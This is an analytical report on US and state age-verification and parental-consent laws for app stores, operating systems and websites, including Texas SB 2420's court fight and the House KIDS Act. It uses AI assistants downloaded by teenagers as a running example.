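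Under both versions, a developer that receives the signal has actual knowledge of the user's age band. For a user under 13, that knowledge triggers COPPA's duties, so an AI company could no longer avoid them by accepting a false birthdate from an 11-year-old. Neither version provides that a parent's consent in the store also counts as consent under COPPA, so the company might have to ask the same parent twice, once through the store and once directly.

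The bill does much less to regulate how an app treats minors. A developer may use the age band to enforce its own age limits, comply with other laws and switch on safety features it has chosen to build. It cannot enforce its terms of service against a minor without parental consent. Neither version requires it to build safety features. The House substitute also lets a developer declare an app closed to minors, and the store must then block minors from downloading or updating it.

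Both versions let stores collect and keep only the data "strictly necessary" to verify age, obtain consent or maintain compliance records. Both require encryption, but neither sets a deadline for deleting the data. Senator Mike Lee's bill, S. 1586, allows stores to keep data for compliance and requires them to share the age band with developers, who may pass it to their own contractors. A one-page summary from his office incorrectly states that the bill prohibits "the retention, sharing, or selling of age category data for any reason". Annual certification by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is voluntary under S. 1586, though the summary describes it as a requirement. The House substitute has no certification.

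Developers have a safe harbour if they relied on the store's information in good faith, met their other duties under the bill and followed accepted standards for age ratings. In the House substitute, a developer that closed its app to minors also qualifies if it took reasonable steps to confirm that the store was blocking them. The safe harbour applies only to claims under the bill. Stores have no equivalent, though a store that uses a reasonable method to determine someone's age does not break the law merely by getting it wrong.

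The FTC would enforce the bill as it enforces its rules against unfair or deceptive practices. State attorneys general could sue in federal court for injunctions and damages, but not over a violation the FTC was already pursuing against the same company. Neither version would let parents sue, although Utah's law lets parents of harmed minors do so, according to Deseret News. Both versions would override state laws "related to the provisions" of the federal law, except contract and tort law.

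Lee's bill would take effect a year after enactment. The FTC would have the same year to publish guidance, so companies might not receive it until the day their duties began. The House substitute would give app stores 18 months to comply and developers two years. It would also require constitutional challenges to the act itself to be filed within 60 days of enactment, long before anyone had to comply.

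### A 14-year-old and an adult install an AI assistant

Suppose the House substitute is in force, and a 14-year-old girl and a 40-year-old man both want a general-purpose AI assistant from the app store. The man opened his store account years ago. The store asks his age and verifies it once, perhaps with a selfie. He then downloads the assistant as he would today. Its developer receives the signal "adult" and learns nothing else about him from the check.

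The girl's mother has to pass the same check. She sets up a parental account, attests that her daughter is in the 13-to-16 band and links the two accounts. When the girl tries to download the assistant, the store shows her mother the disclosure and waits for an answer. The mother agrees, and the company receives the signal "teenager" with confirmation of her consent. If the girl later tries to buy the paid plan through the store, her mother has to approve that too.

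The girl and the man may now have the same assistant. If the company has built a gentler version for teenagers, it knows to give her that one. If it hasn't, the bill lets it give her the same answers as him, including on sex, drugs or self-harm, unless another law forbids it. Her mother's consent was based on a description of the company's data practices and perhaps an age rating, neither of which shows much about how the assistant responds to a distressed teenager.

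If her mother had refused, the girl could have opened the assistant's website in a browser on her phone or a laptop, where no app store sends an age signal and nobody asks for her mother's consent. If she had already used the app and signed in to the website with the same account, the company would know her age band, but neither version specifies whether it must use that information on the website.

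A parent who approves a messaging app also approves any chatbot that comes with it. If the developer adds the chatbot later, the store asks the parent again only if the addition qualifies as a significant change. The House substitute covers apps that come pre-installed on a phone but exempts "core operating system functions", and a phone's built-in assistant could arguably be either. Lee's version does not mention pre-installed apps. Android users can also install some apps directly from a developer's website, and a site that offers only its owner's apps is not an app store under either version's definition.

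### An age entered at set-up

In the main alternative, the operating system passes on an age that someone enters when setting up the device. California adopted this design in AB 1043, its Digital Age Assurance Act, which Governor Newsom signed in October 2025. As enacted, it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The adult who sets up a phone or computer enters the user's birthdate or age, and the operating system converts it into one of four age bands. A developer must request the band when the user downloads and launches its app. The law doesn't require proof of age or parental approval for each download.

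AB 1043 also deals with part of the browser problem. A developer that receives the signal has actual knowledge of the user's age band across the whole product, including its website. If the 14-year-old has used the assistant's app, the company therefore knows her age band when it recognises her on the site, but it receives no signal for a girl who has only ever used the site. Colorado has since passed a law with the same design. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning age attestation for users of computing devices* (2026), the account holder enters a birthdate, age or age bracket at set-up, and apps receive a signal.

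Senators Andy Kim, Cynthia Lummis, Adam Schiff and John Barrasso, two Democrats and two Republicans, introduced a similar federal bill on 22 July 2026. The official title of the U.S. Senate's *Digital Age Assurance Act of 2026* (2026) refers to requiring users "to indicate their age". In a release from Schiff's office, Buffy Wicks, the California assemblymember behind AB 1043, welcomed the bill as building on that law. The sponsors' list of provisions, in The Jewish Press' *Bill to Protect Children Online Through New Age-Reporting Requirements* (2026), goes well beyond California's law. Children under 17 would have to link their accounts to a parent's. Companies could not use the age band for targeted advertising, profiling or "engagement optimization", and penalties would reach $7,500 for a knowing violation, multiplied if several children were affected.

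| | Age bands | How the system learns the age | Parent's approval for each app |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 1586 (Lee) | Under 13, 13–15, 16–17, 18+ | The store verifies it | Required |
| House substitute (James) | Under 13, 13–16, 17, 18+ | The store verifies it, or a verified parent attests to it | Required |
| Federal Digital Age Assurance Act | Under 13, 13–15, 16, 17+ | Someone enters it at set-up | Not among the provisions its sponsors list |
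| California's AB 1043 | Under 13, 13–15, 16–17, 18+ | Someone enters it at set-up | Not required |

The federal bill would send the signal to browsers as well as apps, and to computers as well as phones, but it may not address the 14-year-old's visit to the assistant's website. Only "covered websites" would have to request the signal. The Free Speech Coalition, a trade group for the adult industry, explains in its analysis *Digital Age Assurance Act of 2026* that these are sites that another federal or state law already requires to verify ages. The assistant's website would be exempt until some other law required it to check. The group also points out that the bill has no band for people aged 18 and over. A 17-year-old and a 40-year-old would send the same signal, so a site could not enforce an adults-only rule with the signal alone.

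Its other weakness is that users don't have to prove their birthdate. The design works best when a parent sets up a young child's phone, because the parent has every reason to enter the right date. But a 15-year-old who sets up her own second-hand phone can claim to be 30, and the duty to link a parent's account then doesn't apply. The sponsors accept this risk to protect privacy. Lummis said the bill protects children "by keeping government IDs and facial scans out of the equation". The bill does allow signals based on stronger evidence, including digital credentials and zero-knowledge proofs.

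A third bill, the U.S. Senate's *Parents Over Platforms Act*, keeps age checks in the app store but weakens them. Stores would have to ask users to declare their ages and could choose to make reasonable efforts to establish the age band. Mortimer (2026) writes in *PPI Statement on the House Energy and Commerce Committee’s Kids’ Online Safety* that House leaders left this bipartisan bill out of the March 2026 markup after talks between the parties collapsed. He warns that a child safety bill that passes committee on a party-line vote "has no path in the Senate".

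### Who wants the check where

Apple and Google run both the app stores and the operating systems, so it is a little misleading to describe this dispute as app store against operating system. Either design would make them ask for users' ages and send age signals. The bills differ on whether someone has to prove the age and whether a parent has to approve each app. Lee's bill requires both, which makes it much more expensive for Apple and Google and more intrusive for their adult customers.

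Meta supports Lee's bill. The best argument for its position is that an adult who proves his age to Apple would not need to send a selfie to Instagram, a chatbot company and a dating app, so fewer companies would hold sensitive documents. Lee wants to bring age verification "to the source of the problem", according to a statement quoted in Deseret News. Paul Burch, an Alabama sheriff, argues in *Congress should pass the App Store Accountability Act* (2026) that the bill would put parents in control of what their children download. Mitchell reports that 83% of Americans supported age verification in app stores in a poll commissioned by the American Principles Project, which favours the policy, though people who support the idea may not support every duty in the bill.

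The one-check argument is sound for adults who use apps from a single store. It is weaker for families, because parents still have to answer a separate request for each app. It doesn't apply to websites, which would have to run their own checks if another law required them.

Meta also has a commercial reason to prefer this arrangement, since Apple and Google would pay for the checks and be responsible for them. One advocate who had worked on the Kids Online Safety Act told Mitchell they were "very concerned" by Meta's reported decision to drop its opposition to the June package. Mitchell attributes that decision partly to Lee's bill, which could move some liability from Meta to Apple and Google. The bill's text only partly supports this suspicion. Meta would gain a safe harbour against claims under the bill, but not under any other law, and the age signal would prevent it from arguing that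 it did not know a user was a child.

Apple and Google oppose the bill. Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, went to the Capitol on 10 December 2025 to lobby against it and ask for a version that leaves more responsibility with parents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Apple's Cook Presses Congress Over Child Online Safety Bill* (2025). The bill would require the two companies to verify the ages of nearly all American adults who own a smartphone, more than 200 million people, most of whom want only what a minor could lawfully have.

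A related objection, and an accurate one, is that the bill restricts a weather app or a Bible app in the same way as a gambling app. Both versions define an app as more or less any software a user can run, and the consent duty has no exception for harmless apps. A 16-year-old would need a parent's approval to download a Bible app, and the app's developer would have to request her age band even if it didn't want that information. Supporters can reply that approving a weather app takes a parent a few seconds, and that even a weather app may collect a child's location. But a parent who gets such requests every week may well stop reading them, and so give a companion chatbot no more attention than a weather app. A narrower bill could require consent only for apps above a certain age rating, but Congress would then have to decide who sets the ratings, which both versions avoid.

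The federal Digital Age Assurance Act avoids the consent problem but would still spread data more widely, because every app would have to request the signal. The Parents Over Platforms Act would make the signal available to developers of "covered applications". Some critics reject any such compromise. In *Watchdog Sounds Alarm on Reckless ‘Online Safety’ Bills* (2026), David McGarry of the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, a free-market group, objects to age verification "at any level of the tech stack". His objection applies fully to Lee's bill but much less to a birthdate that a parent types in.

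The companies have taken the dispute to the states. Alabama's app store law, which Meta backed, takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state's attorney general, Steve Marshall, has been asking parents to help write its rules (Everett, 2026, *Apple and Google’s trade group sued Marshall over Meta-backed app store law*). The Computer & Communications Industry Association, Apple and Google's trade group, announced a First Amendment challenge to the law in late October (Jones, 2026, *CCIA Files Lawsuit Arguing Alabama’s App Store Law Likely Violates First Amendment*).

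## Texas's app store law in practice

Texas has its own App Store Accountability Act, Senate Bill 2420, which the state has been free to enforce since late May 2026. The law shares the federal bill's basic design, so it serves as a practical test of it. The test is incomplete because Apple and Google apply the new rules only to new accounts and the courts have not finally decided whether the law is constitutional.

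### Where Texas goes further than the federal bill

Texas requires developers to give every app and in-app purchase an age rating and to tell the app store what content led to it, according to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas in *Computer & Communications Industry Association v. Paxton* (2025). The ratings use the same four age bands as Senator Lee's bill, and the store must display both the rating and the reasons for it. Neither version of the federal bill requires age ratings, so a mother deciding whether her 14-year-old may have an AI assistant would learn more under the Texas law. But an assistant composes its answers on the spot, so its developer can only predict what they will contain.

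App stores in Texas also have to check more about parents. They must verify, by a "commercially reasonable method", that the person approving a download is an adult with legal authority to make decisions for the child. That person must approve each download and purchase separately, because the law forbids blanket consent. They must also consent again if the app's rating, functionality or user experience changes materially, much as under Lee's bill.

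The consent rules have two narrow exceptions, for certain emergency-service apps and for apps from nonprofits that run college admission or placement tests. The law does not cover apps pre-installed on a phone.

The state attorney general, Ken Paxton, enforces the law by treating violations as deceptive trade practices. The district court put the maximum penalty at $10,000 per violation. CCIA's *Litigation to Protect Free Speech and Interstate Commerce*, a page by the trade group that is challenging the law, puts it at $50,000. Even the lower figure could ruin a small company, since a hundred unapproved downloads could cost it $1 million if a court counted each one as a separate violation.

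### The December 2025 injunction

Apple and Google's trade group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), sued on 16 October 2025. The advocacy group Students Engaged in Advancing Texas (SEAT) and two Texas minors filed a separate suit the same day. Their law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), objected that the law makes adults as well as minors prove their age before downloading anything. Both suits relied on the First Amendment, and CCIA also argued that the law violates the Fourteenth Amendment and the Commerce Clause, which limits states' power to burden interstate trade.

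Judge Robert Pitman issued preliminary injunctions in both cases on 23 December, nine days before the law was due to take effect. A preliminary injunction blocks enforcement while a case continues. To get one, challengers must show, among other things, that they are likely to win. In the industry case, Pitman compared the law to one that would require bookshops to check every customer's age at the door and to get a parent's consent before a teenager could enter, and again before the teenager could buy a book.

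Pitman applied strict scrutiny, which required Texas to show that the law was the least restrictive means of achieving a compelling interest. He chose this test partly because the law's exceptions favoured some subjects over others. A teenager could freely download an app from the College Board, which runs the SAT, but not one from a newspaper. Texas had also acknowledged at the hearing that it wanted to shield minors from speech it considered harmful.

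The second reason is stronger. Texas could remove the first objection by requiring teenagers to get permission for the College Board's app too, but the law would then restrict more speech.

Pitman accepted that children face serious harm online and cited a brief that described suicides after chatbot conversations. But the law covers the Associated Press, the fitness app Strava and the meditation app Calm as well as chatbots and social media. He wrote that Texas had no evidence that downloading just any app without permission endangers a child's health. He added that the law would fail even intermediate scrutiny, the easier test. He refused Texas's suggestion to block only the exceptions, because legislators had added them as part of a compromise and removing them would mean rewriting the statute.

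The bill's author, state senator Angela Paxton, told The Texas Tribune that its drafters had built it to survive court challenges.

### The Fifth Circuit's stay

Texas appealed and asked for a stay, which would suspend the injunctions. Pitman refused in May 2026. On 28 May three judges of the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, granted a temporary stay in a two-paragraph order that gave no reasons, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fifth Circuit Lifts Block on Texas Age Requirements for Apps* (2026). The law professor Eric Goldman objected in *Fifth Circuit Keeps Doing Fifth Circuit Things* that an unexplained order of this kind is "virtually impossible to appeal". His complaint was fair, although he opposes all age-check mandates.

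The Fifth Circuit judges gave their reasons a week later, on 4 June, in *Students Engaged in Advancing Texas v. Paxton* (2026). They thought Pitman had probably erred at almost every step.

Their main disagreement was over which legal test applies. The judges wrote that the law regulates, at most, commercial speech, meaning speech that proposes a transaction. They reasoned that even a listing for a free app does this, because users exchange their data for it. Texas needs only a "reasonable fit" between its goals and its restrictions on commercial speech. The judges found that letting parents supervise downloads reasonably fits the goal of protecting children's data, safety and privacy. In a footnote, they suggested that the law might not regulate speech at all.

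They did not think the exceptions changed this. The emergency exception depends on why people need a service, and the testing exception depends on who runs the app. A court could also strike out the testing exception and keep the rest of the law. They also did not find the rule on material changes too vague. They wrote that a change is material if it could influence whether a parent lets a child keep using the app.

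The judges also thought the challengers had asked for too much. To strike down a whole law under the First Amendment, challengers must show that its unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones, and the judges considered it "highly unlikely" that these challengers had. Pitman's injunctions had barred Texas from enforcing the law against anyone. If the challengers deserved any relief, the judges wrote, it should protect only the SEAT plaintiffs and identified CCIA members. Such an injunction would still shield the biggest stores from enforcement. A small developer outside CCIA would still have to comply but might no longer receive the age signals it needs to do so.

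The commercial speech argument may be too broad, since buying a newspaper or a novel is also a transaction. Pitman had cited *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), in which the Supreme Court applied strict scrutiny to a law on selling violent video games to minors. That law also regulated sales, but the Fifth Circuit's order does not mention the case. In its *Amicus Brief to the Supreme Court of the United States* (2026), ITIF accuses the judges of treating "seemingly much of the internet" as commercial speech. This overstates the order, which concerns app store transactions and not everything people later read in an app, though preventing a teenager from downloading a news app also prevents them from reading it.

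The order is also weaker than its confident tone suggests, because it predicts the outcome of the appeal without deciding it, and one of the three judges, Catharina Haynes, joined only the sentence granting the stay.

### The Supreme Court and the pending appeal

Both groups of challengers asked the Supreme Court to lift the stay. It refused on 6 July in two one-sentence orders, *Computer & Communications Indus. Assn. v. Paxton* (2026) and *SEAT v. Paxton* (2026). *Supreme Court won't block Texas app-store age check* (Stanciuc, 2026) attributes the refusal to Justice Samuel Alito, but the orders show that he referred both applications to the full Court. The refusal lets Texas enforce the law during the appeal, but because the justices gave no reasons, it does not show that they consider the law constitutional.

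The Fifth Circuit heard the appeal on 4 August. William Peterson, the Texas solicitor general, compared app stores to shopping malls rather than bookshops. He said the law was "about entering contracts" and so had nothing to do with content, according to *A court is weighing whether Texas can require age checks* (Sellers, 2026), which cites the Austin American-Statesman. The argument has some force, because a child who downloads an app accepts terms she doesn't understand, which cover her data and sometimes waive her right to sue. But a law concerned only with contracts would have little need for age ratings or descriptions of an app's content. Texas had also told a lower court that legislators wanted to keep minors from "harmful" material, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court lets Texas restrict minors' access to app stores* (2026).

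The court appears not to have ruled by early December. Its decision will settle only whether Texas may enforce the law while the case goes to trial, which CCIA (2026) says could take "months or years".

A July ruling by another Fifth Circuit panel could affect the students' suit. It concerned HB 18, an earlier Texas law that requires online services to monitor and filter what minors see. Mealey's *Split 5th Circuit Affirms One Injunction, Vacates Another* (2026) reports that the judges kept the filtering duty blocked because it conflicts with Section 230, the federal law that shields online services from liability for what users post. They also found that the student plaintiffs lacked standing to sue. The full court has agreed to rehear the case, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Will Review Texas Content-Filtering Law Ruling*. SEAT was also a plaintiff in the HB 18 case, so a similar finding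 on standing could threaten its app store suit, although CCIA's would continue.

### What Texans see when they open an account

Apple and Google suspended their Texas plans after the December injunctions. Google Play's *Update on the Age Verification Bill in Texas* told developers that Texans would not need a new age check to use the store. Both companies quickly restarted their plans after the Fifth Circuit's temporary stay on 28 May. Google now sends age signals for eligible Texans who created accounts after that date, according to its *Use Play Age Signals API (beta)*. Apple's rules cover accounts created in Texas from 4 June.

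Adults opening a new Apple account in Texas must confirm they are 18 or over before using certain services or features. Anyone younger must belong to a Family Sharing group, which links the accounts of a household. Apple also switches on Ask to Buy for every minor, so a parent gets a request for each download or purchase, whatever the app's age rating. Apple shares the age range of every new account holder with developers, and the account holder can't turn this off. Parents can withdraw consent for an app they have approved.

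Parents can't switch off Ask to Buy. A couple who trust their 17-year-old to choose her own apps still have to approve a calculator app. The law takes away a choice these parents used to have, although its supporters present it as a way of giving parents control.

Tech Times' *Texas App Store Age Verification Active* (2026) says the change ends anonymous access and puts a "verified identity" behind every new Apple account. That description goes beyond the statute, which requires a store to verify only the user's age band and lets the store choose the method. Parents have to prove more, because the store must also establish their authority over the child.

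Existing accounts are exempt, according to the same article. Stanciuc describes the statute as tying the check to opening an account, so the companies' reading is reasonable. But a 15-year-old who opened an account in 2024 can keep downloading apps without the new consent step unless her parents have set their own controls, and she has a reason never to open a new account. The law will therefore reach teenagers slowly, mainly as younger children get their first accounts.

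### What developers have to build

Apple gave developers four tools, according to a company notice cited by 9to5Mac. The most important is the Declared Age Range API, which apps use to request a user's age range. The Significant Change API handles a parent's consent to a changed app. The other two are a new age rating property in StoreKit, Apple's framework for purchases, and notifications that the App Store sends to a developer's server.

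Developers must rebuild their apps with Apple's iOS 26.2 development kit to receive all the signals, according to a reply in *Declared Age Range*, a thread on Apple's developer forum. Another developer in the thread complained that the interface was missing on several Apple platforms, a problem for apps with watch or Vision Pro versions.

Apps call Google's equivalent, the Play Age Signals API, while they are running. But Google leaves more of the work of complying with the law to developers. In guidance from before the law took effect, Google said developers must decide what counts as a significant change. They can report a change in Google's developer console and then look up whether the parent has approved it. Google Play will not disable the app while the parent's approval is pending.

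This last choice is legally risky. Pitman read the statute as requiring stores to revoke a minor's access after a material change. If he was right, Google's design leaves out one of the store's own duties. If developers have to do the blocking, each must build a screen that blocks minors until a parent agrees.

Developers have also reported errors in Apple's system. In *Age assurance in Texas*, a forum post, a developer wrote that Apple's interface marked age sharing as compulsory for certain Texas users but still let them decline. When they did, the app received no age range. Another developer found in July 2026 that the interface did not recognise a Texas account as covered by the age rules. That may not have been a fault, because a test account created before 4 June would be exempt. These are individual reports from people testing their own apps, so they show that the signal can fail but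 not how often.

A developer who receives no age signal risks a penalty for admitting a user who is 14, but may turn away an adult customer by blocking everyone without a signal. One developer planned to block anyone who refused to share an age, was too young for the app's rating or had only declared an age without proof. In *Guidance on implementing Declared Age Range API in response to Texas SB2420*, the developer admitted being unsure about some cases.

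### The cost to small developers

The Fifth Circuit called the burden on stores and developers "minimal" because stores may use commercially reasonable checks and developers may rate their apps by widely adopted industry standards. A developer who applies those standards consistently and in good faith is not liable for a wrong rating. Developers also don't have to check ages themselves, which would cost far more than reading an age signal from Apple.

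But the judges did not discuss the engineering. A one-person company has to rebuild its app, test it with users of different ages, rate each in-app purchase and decide which updates need a parent's consent. Being small does little to reduce these costs. In December 2025 developers complained in *Declared Age Range*, another forum page, that they couldn't test the age tools properly before release. One asked whether an app selling physical goods could carry on as usual and found no guidance from Apple. *Amicus Brief in re CCIA v Paxton* (2025), from ACT, a trade group that speaks for small developers, supported the challenge.

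The litigation added to the cost. Many companies stopped preparing after the injunctions and had to resume once the law took effect, according to Morrison Foerster's *Texas App Store Law Takes Effect After Fifth Circuit Stays Preliminary Injunction* (2026). Developers who had relied on the district court's injunctions had no time to finish before the law applied.

Paxton appears not to have sued anyone under SB 2420 so far. The penalties for violating it are in Texas's deceptive trade practices law. Paxton used that law in May 2026 to sue Netflix and, separately, Meta and WhatsApp, according to Crowell & Moring's *Texas Targets Big Tech With Wave of Suits and Investigations* (2026).

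### What a federal law would inherit

Texas leaves little doubt that Apple and Google can run such a system. They had it working within days of the stay because they had built most of it for the original January deadline. They can also use the same tools elsewhere. Google was already sending age signals in Brazil in March, and Apple offered its tools for the Utah and Louisiana laws.

A national law would be harder to carry out. The House substitute would make stores verify existing accounts within 18 months, which the Texas rollout has not tested. Stores would have to ask adults who have used their phones for years to prove their age, and decide what to do about those who ignore the request, two problems Texas has mostly avoided.

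Small developers would probably prefer one federal law to several state ones, if it actually replaced them. Both federal versions would spare developers Texas's compulsory ratings, and the House substitute would give them two years to prepare. They would still have to rebuild their apps and handle missing signals for users across the country.

A federal statute would also face some of the same legal challenges.

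| Dispute in Texas | Under the federal bill |
|---|---|
| Whether strict or intermediate scrutiny applies | Continues, because both versions require age checks and parental consent for almost every app |
| Exceptions that favour some subjects | Largely disappears, because the consent duty has no exception for harmless apps such as admission tests |
| Compulsory age ratings | Disappears, because ratings stay voluntary |
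| Vague rules on changes to an app | Continues under Lee's bill, and to a lesser extent under the House substitute |
| Burden on interstate commerce | Disappears, because that limit applies only to states |

The first dispute matters most. If the Fifth Circuit's view prevails, Congress could require parental consent for almost any app by regulating the download as a transaction. Pitman's view would limit Congress to a much narrower law, perhaps one covering only apps with a proven risk to children.

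The House substitute's 60-day limit on constitutional challenges would also make the law harder to challenge. Challengers would have to attack the whole law based on predictions, before any signal had failed, and the Fifth Circuit thought the Texas challengers were highly unlikely to win that kind of case. Even if they won an early injunction, it might protect only the companies that had sued.

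## The House KIDS Act and the Senate's Kids Online Safety Act

Congress has come closest to passing an age verification mandate with a bill that does not cover app stores. The Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act (KIDS Act), which the House passed on 29 June 2026 by 267 to 117, would require pornography sites to check visitors' ages. It also contains a version of the Kids Online Safety Act, which expressly does not require age checks but may push social media companies to make them. The committee that assembled the package had approved the App Store Accountability Act in March, but the package does not include it.

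The vote is weaker evidence of support for age verification than the margin suggests. House leaders brought the KIDS Act to the floor under suspension of the rules, a fast-track procedure that allows no floor amendments and requires a two-thirds majority. With 384 members voting, the bill needed 256 votes and passed with 11 to spare. Members had to accept or reject the whole bill. In *Bipartisan Smorgasbord of Children’s Online Safety Legislation Passes the House*, Bernard (2026) counts 12 measures in the package besides the Kids Online Safety Act and COPPA 2.0, an update of the 1998 children's privacy law.

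The White House's AI plans may also have helped the bill advance. Zweifel-Keegan writes in *Unpacking the scope of the KIDS Act* that the negotiators expected the White House to back their compromise, perhaps in return for help with AI preemption later. The vote does show that a bipartisan majority would accept a mandate for pornography sites as part of a wider bill.

### The mandate for pornography sites

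Title I of the KIDS Act is the House version of the SCREEN Act. According to the text in the Congressional Record (2026), it covers a public website or other online platform if more than a third of its material is "sexual material harmful to minors" and the provider knowingly makes that material available. The title does not specify whether to measure that share by files, pages or hours of video.

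The threshold is based on the proportion of sexual material on a site, not the amount. A platform with 10 million pornographic videos and 25 million other videos would be exempt because only 29% of its videos would be pornographic, while a blog with 40 pornographic pictures out of 100 would have to check ages. This exempts general social networks even if they carry a lot of pornography, and it gives a site just above the threshold a reason to add harmless material to get below it.

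The definition of sexual material covers only pictures, films and other visual depictions. It has three parts, and an image must meet all of them:

- taken as a whole and with respect to minors, it appeals to a prurient interest in nudity, sex or excretion
- it shows real or simulated sexual acts, or a lewd exhibition of the genitals, in a way that is patently offensive with respect to what is suitable for minors
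- taken as a whole, it lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value for minors

The definition covers child pornography even when it does not meet the three parts. The definition adapts the legal test for obscenity to minors, so it includes much pornography that adults may lawfully see. An anatomical drawing in a sex education guide would not be covered, because it has serious value for teenagers. The definition also excludes written stories and audio, however explicit, as well as a chatbot that produces only erotic text. It is less clear whether the bill covers an AI image generator devoted to pornography, because the generator makes its pictures on request and the bill does not explain how to calculate their share of its "material".

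A covered site must use "commercially available" technology to identify minors and block them from the sexual material. It may leave any other pages open to them. This title defines a minor as anyone under 18, while most of the KIDS Act sets the cutoff at 17.

The technology has to determine whether it is "more likely than not" that a user is a minor, which is an undemanding standard. If face estimation software puts a visitor's age at 19, and 40% of people who get that result are 17 or younger, the visitor is more likely than not an adult, so the site could apparently let her in. A site that wanted to keep out nearly all minors would use another method to check anyone the software estimated to be younger than, say, 25. The bill does not require such a margin or set a maximum error rate.

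The FTC might fill the gap. The title directs it to consult engineers, child safety advocates, privacy specialists and verification companies on matters including the "standards and metrics" for deciding whether a user is a minor. Bernard reads this as giving the FTC some leeway to create specific standards. But the title does not expressly require it to write any, so sites might have to choose their methods before they know what the FTC considers good enough.

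Asking visitors to confirm that they are adults would no longer be enough. Sites would also have to take "reasonable measures" against circumvention. The bill does not define "reasonable measures", which could mean blocking known virtual private networks or only stopping a visitor from reusing someone else's age-check result.

The title does not require anyone to submit government identification, but it does not forbid sites from demanding it, so a site could accept only driving licences. Most sites would probably offer face estimation as well, since each extra step drives visitors away, but the bill leaves that choice to the site, not to the person being checked.

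Under the SCREEN Act, a site may not collect, keep, disclose or use age-check data beyond what is "strictly necessary" to carry out the check. The App Store Accountability Act uses the same words but also lets stores keep data to maintain compliance records. The SCREEN Act has no such allowance, so a site that deletes everything promptly may have trouble proving to the FTC that it checked anyone. The act sets no fixed deadline for deletion. A site that hires a verification company remains liable for meeting the title's requirements.

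The duties would begin one year after enactment. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would have to report within three years of enactment, so it would have at most two years of evidence. The report would cover how well the checks worked, how many sites complied, how they protected data and how the checks affected speech.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act* (2026), the text as it stood a week before the vote, also contains a rule near its end that nothing in the act may require companies to collect personal information about age "not already collected in the normal course of business". Pornography sites do not normally collect selfies or birth records, so a site could argue that it does not have to start. A court would probably reject this argument because it would leave Title I with almost no effect, and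 judges usually let a specific duty prevail over a general caveat. Bernard lists the same rule among the caveats in the bill that passed and questions how well they fit with its main provisions.

The SCREEN Act is a limited guide to what the House would accept because it is much narrower than the App Store Accountability Act. It affects people who visit one kind of site, while the app store bill affects nearly every adult with a smartphone. The SCREEN Act also follows laws that many Republican-leaning states already have, and the Supreme Court has upheld the one in Texas.

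### How much a platform must know

The House's Kids Online Safety Act covers platforms whose primary purpose is sharing content made by users, if they also let people find and follow each other, use features that encourage people to stay longer, and use personal information for advertising or recommendations. Instagram and TikTok would qualify. An AI assistant that answers one person at a time would not, though an app built around sharing chatbot characters made by its users might. The KIDS Act deals with chatbots in a separate title.

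Covered platforms would need reasonable policies against four harms to people under 17: severe threats of violence; sexual exploitation; drugs, alcohol, tobacco and gambling; and financial harm from deceptive practices. They would also have to give minors tools to limit messages from other users, hide their online status, control recommendations and reduce features that lead to compulsive use. The most protective setting would be the default. Parents would get tools to see and limit the time a minor spends on the platform. Platforms could not show minors ads for alcohol or gambling.

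Most of these duties apply only to someone the platform "knows" is a minor. Congress has used several definitions of "knows", and the definition largely determines how much pressure a platform is under to check ages.

| Definition of "know" | Where it appears | What the government would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Actual knowledge | COPPA today, for general-audience services | The company had learned the user's age |
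| Actual knowledge or wilful disregard | The March 2026 version of the House bill; the passed bill's rules on market research and data brokers | Failing actual knowledge, the company believed the user was very probably a minor and deliberately avoided finding out |
| Actual knowledge or knowledge "fairly implied on the basis of objective circumstances" | The Senate's Kids Online Safety Act | Failing actual knowledge, the circumstances pointed to a minor |
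| "Know or should have known" | The House's Kids Online Safety Act, as passed | Failing actual knowledge, a reasonably diligent company would have found out |

Suppose a 15-year-old girl tells a platform that she is 21, then follows her high school's accounts and posts a picture captioned "first day of tenth grade". Under the March version, the company could probably have kept treating her as an adult unless investigators found evidence that it suspected she was a minor and deliberately avoided finding out. Such evidence is hard to get, and most companies would take care not to create any. Under the version that passed, her posts might be enough evidence, because a diligent company would have noticed them.

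The Senate's wording would probably produce the same result here, and Bernard thinks the two standards are likely close. The results could differ if the girl had posted nothing that suggested her age. Under "fairly implied", a court would look at the circumstances, while under "should have known", the government could argue that the company ought to have looked harder.

Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, attacked the March version for leaving technology companies a "giant loophole", according to Biometric Update's *House Republicans gut KOSA as they advance new child safety bill*. He then negotiated the June text with the committee's Republican chairman, Brett Guthrie, and the stricter definition was one result. It answered a complaint from child safety advocates but also strengthened the case against age checks, because companies could no longer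 claim ignorance so easily.

### Whether the bill forces age checks

Section 220 of the KIDS Act provides that nothing in the House's Kids Online Safety Act requires a platform to install an "age gating or age verification functionality". Supporters cite this when they say the bill does not require age verification. EFF (2026) agrees that this is technically true but thinks the disclaimer "starts to look hollow" beside the rest of the text. It argues that the bill makes platforms give minors special settings and parental tools whenever they should have known a user's age, and that platforms cannot identify minors without checking adults too. After the House vote, EFF predicted that the act would lead to "mandatory age checks".

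The dispute is about what a "reasonably diligent" company would do. If diligence includes asking every user for a selfie, the bill requires age checks and section 220 has no effect. Courts try to avoid readings that make a clause pointless, so a judge would probably measure diligence by what a company could have learned from information it already held. The act-wide rule against requiring companies to collect new age data supports the same reading.

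On that view, Section 220 would protect a company that decides not to check ages, so the FTC could not win a case against the platform just by showing that a face scan would have revealed the 15-year-old's age. The FTC could win by showing that her posts, her list of friends or the company's own advertising profile of her had already revealed it.

EFF is therefore right that the bill creates pressure, but "mandatory" overstates it. The bill mainly pushes platforms to infer age from behaviour, because large platforms already hold the data and can analyse it without asking users for more. This is less intrusive than requiring a passport upload, but it still reduces privacy because it gives the company a legal reason to search every user's activity for signs of age. The software will also mistake some adults for teenagers, and those adults will usually have to provide a selfie or a document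 to get their ordinary accounts back.

The Congressional Research Service's *Kids Online Safety Act* (2026) says that some companies might verify ages to be sure of complying, while others might change their service for all users.

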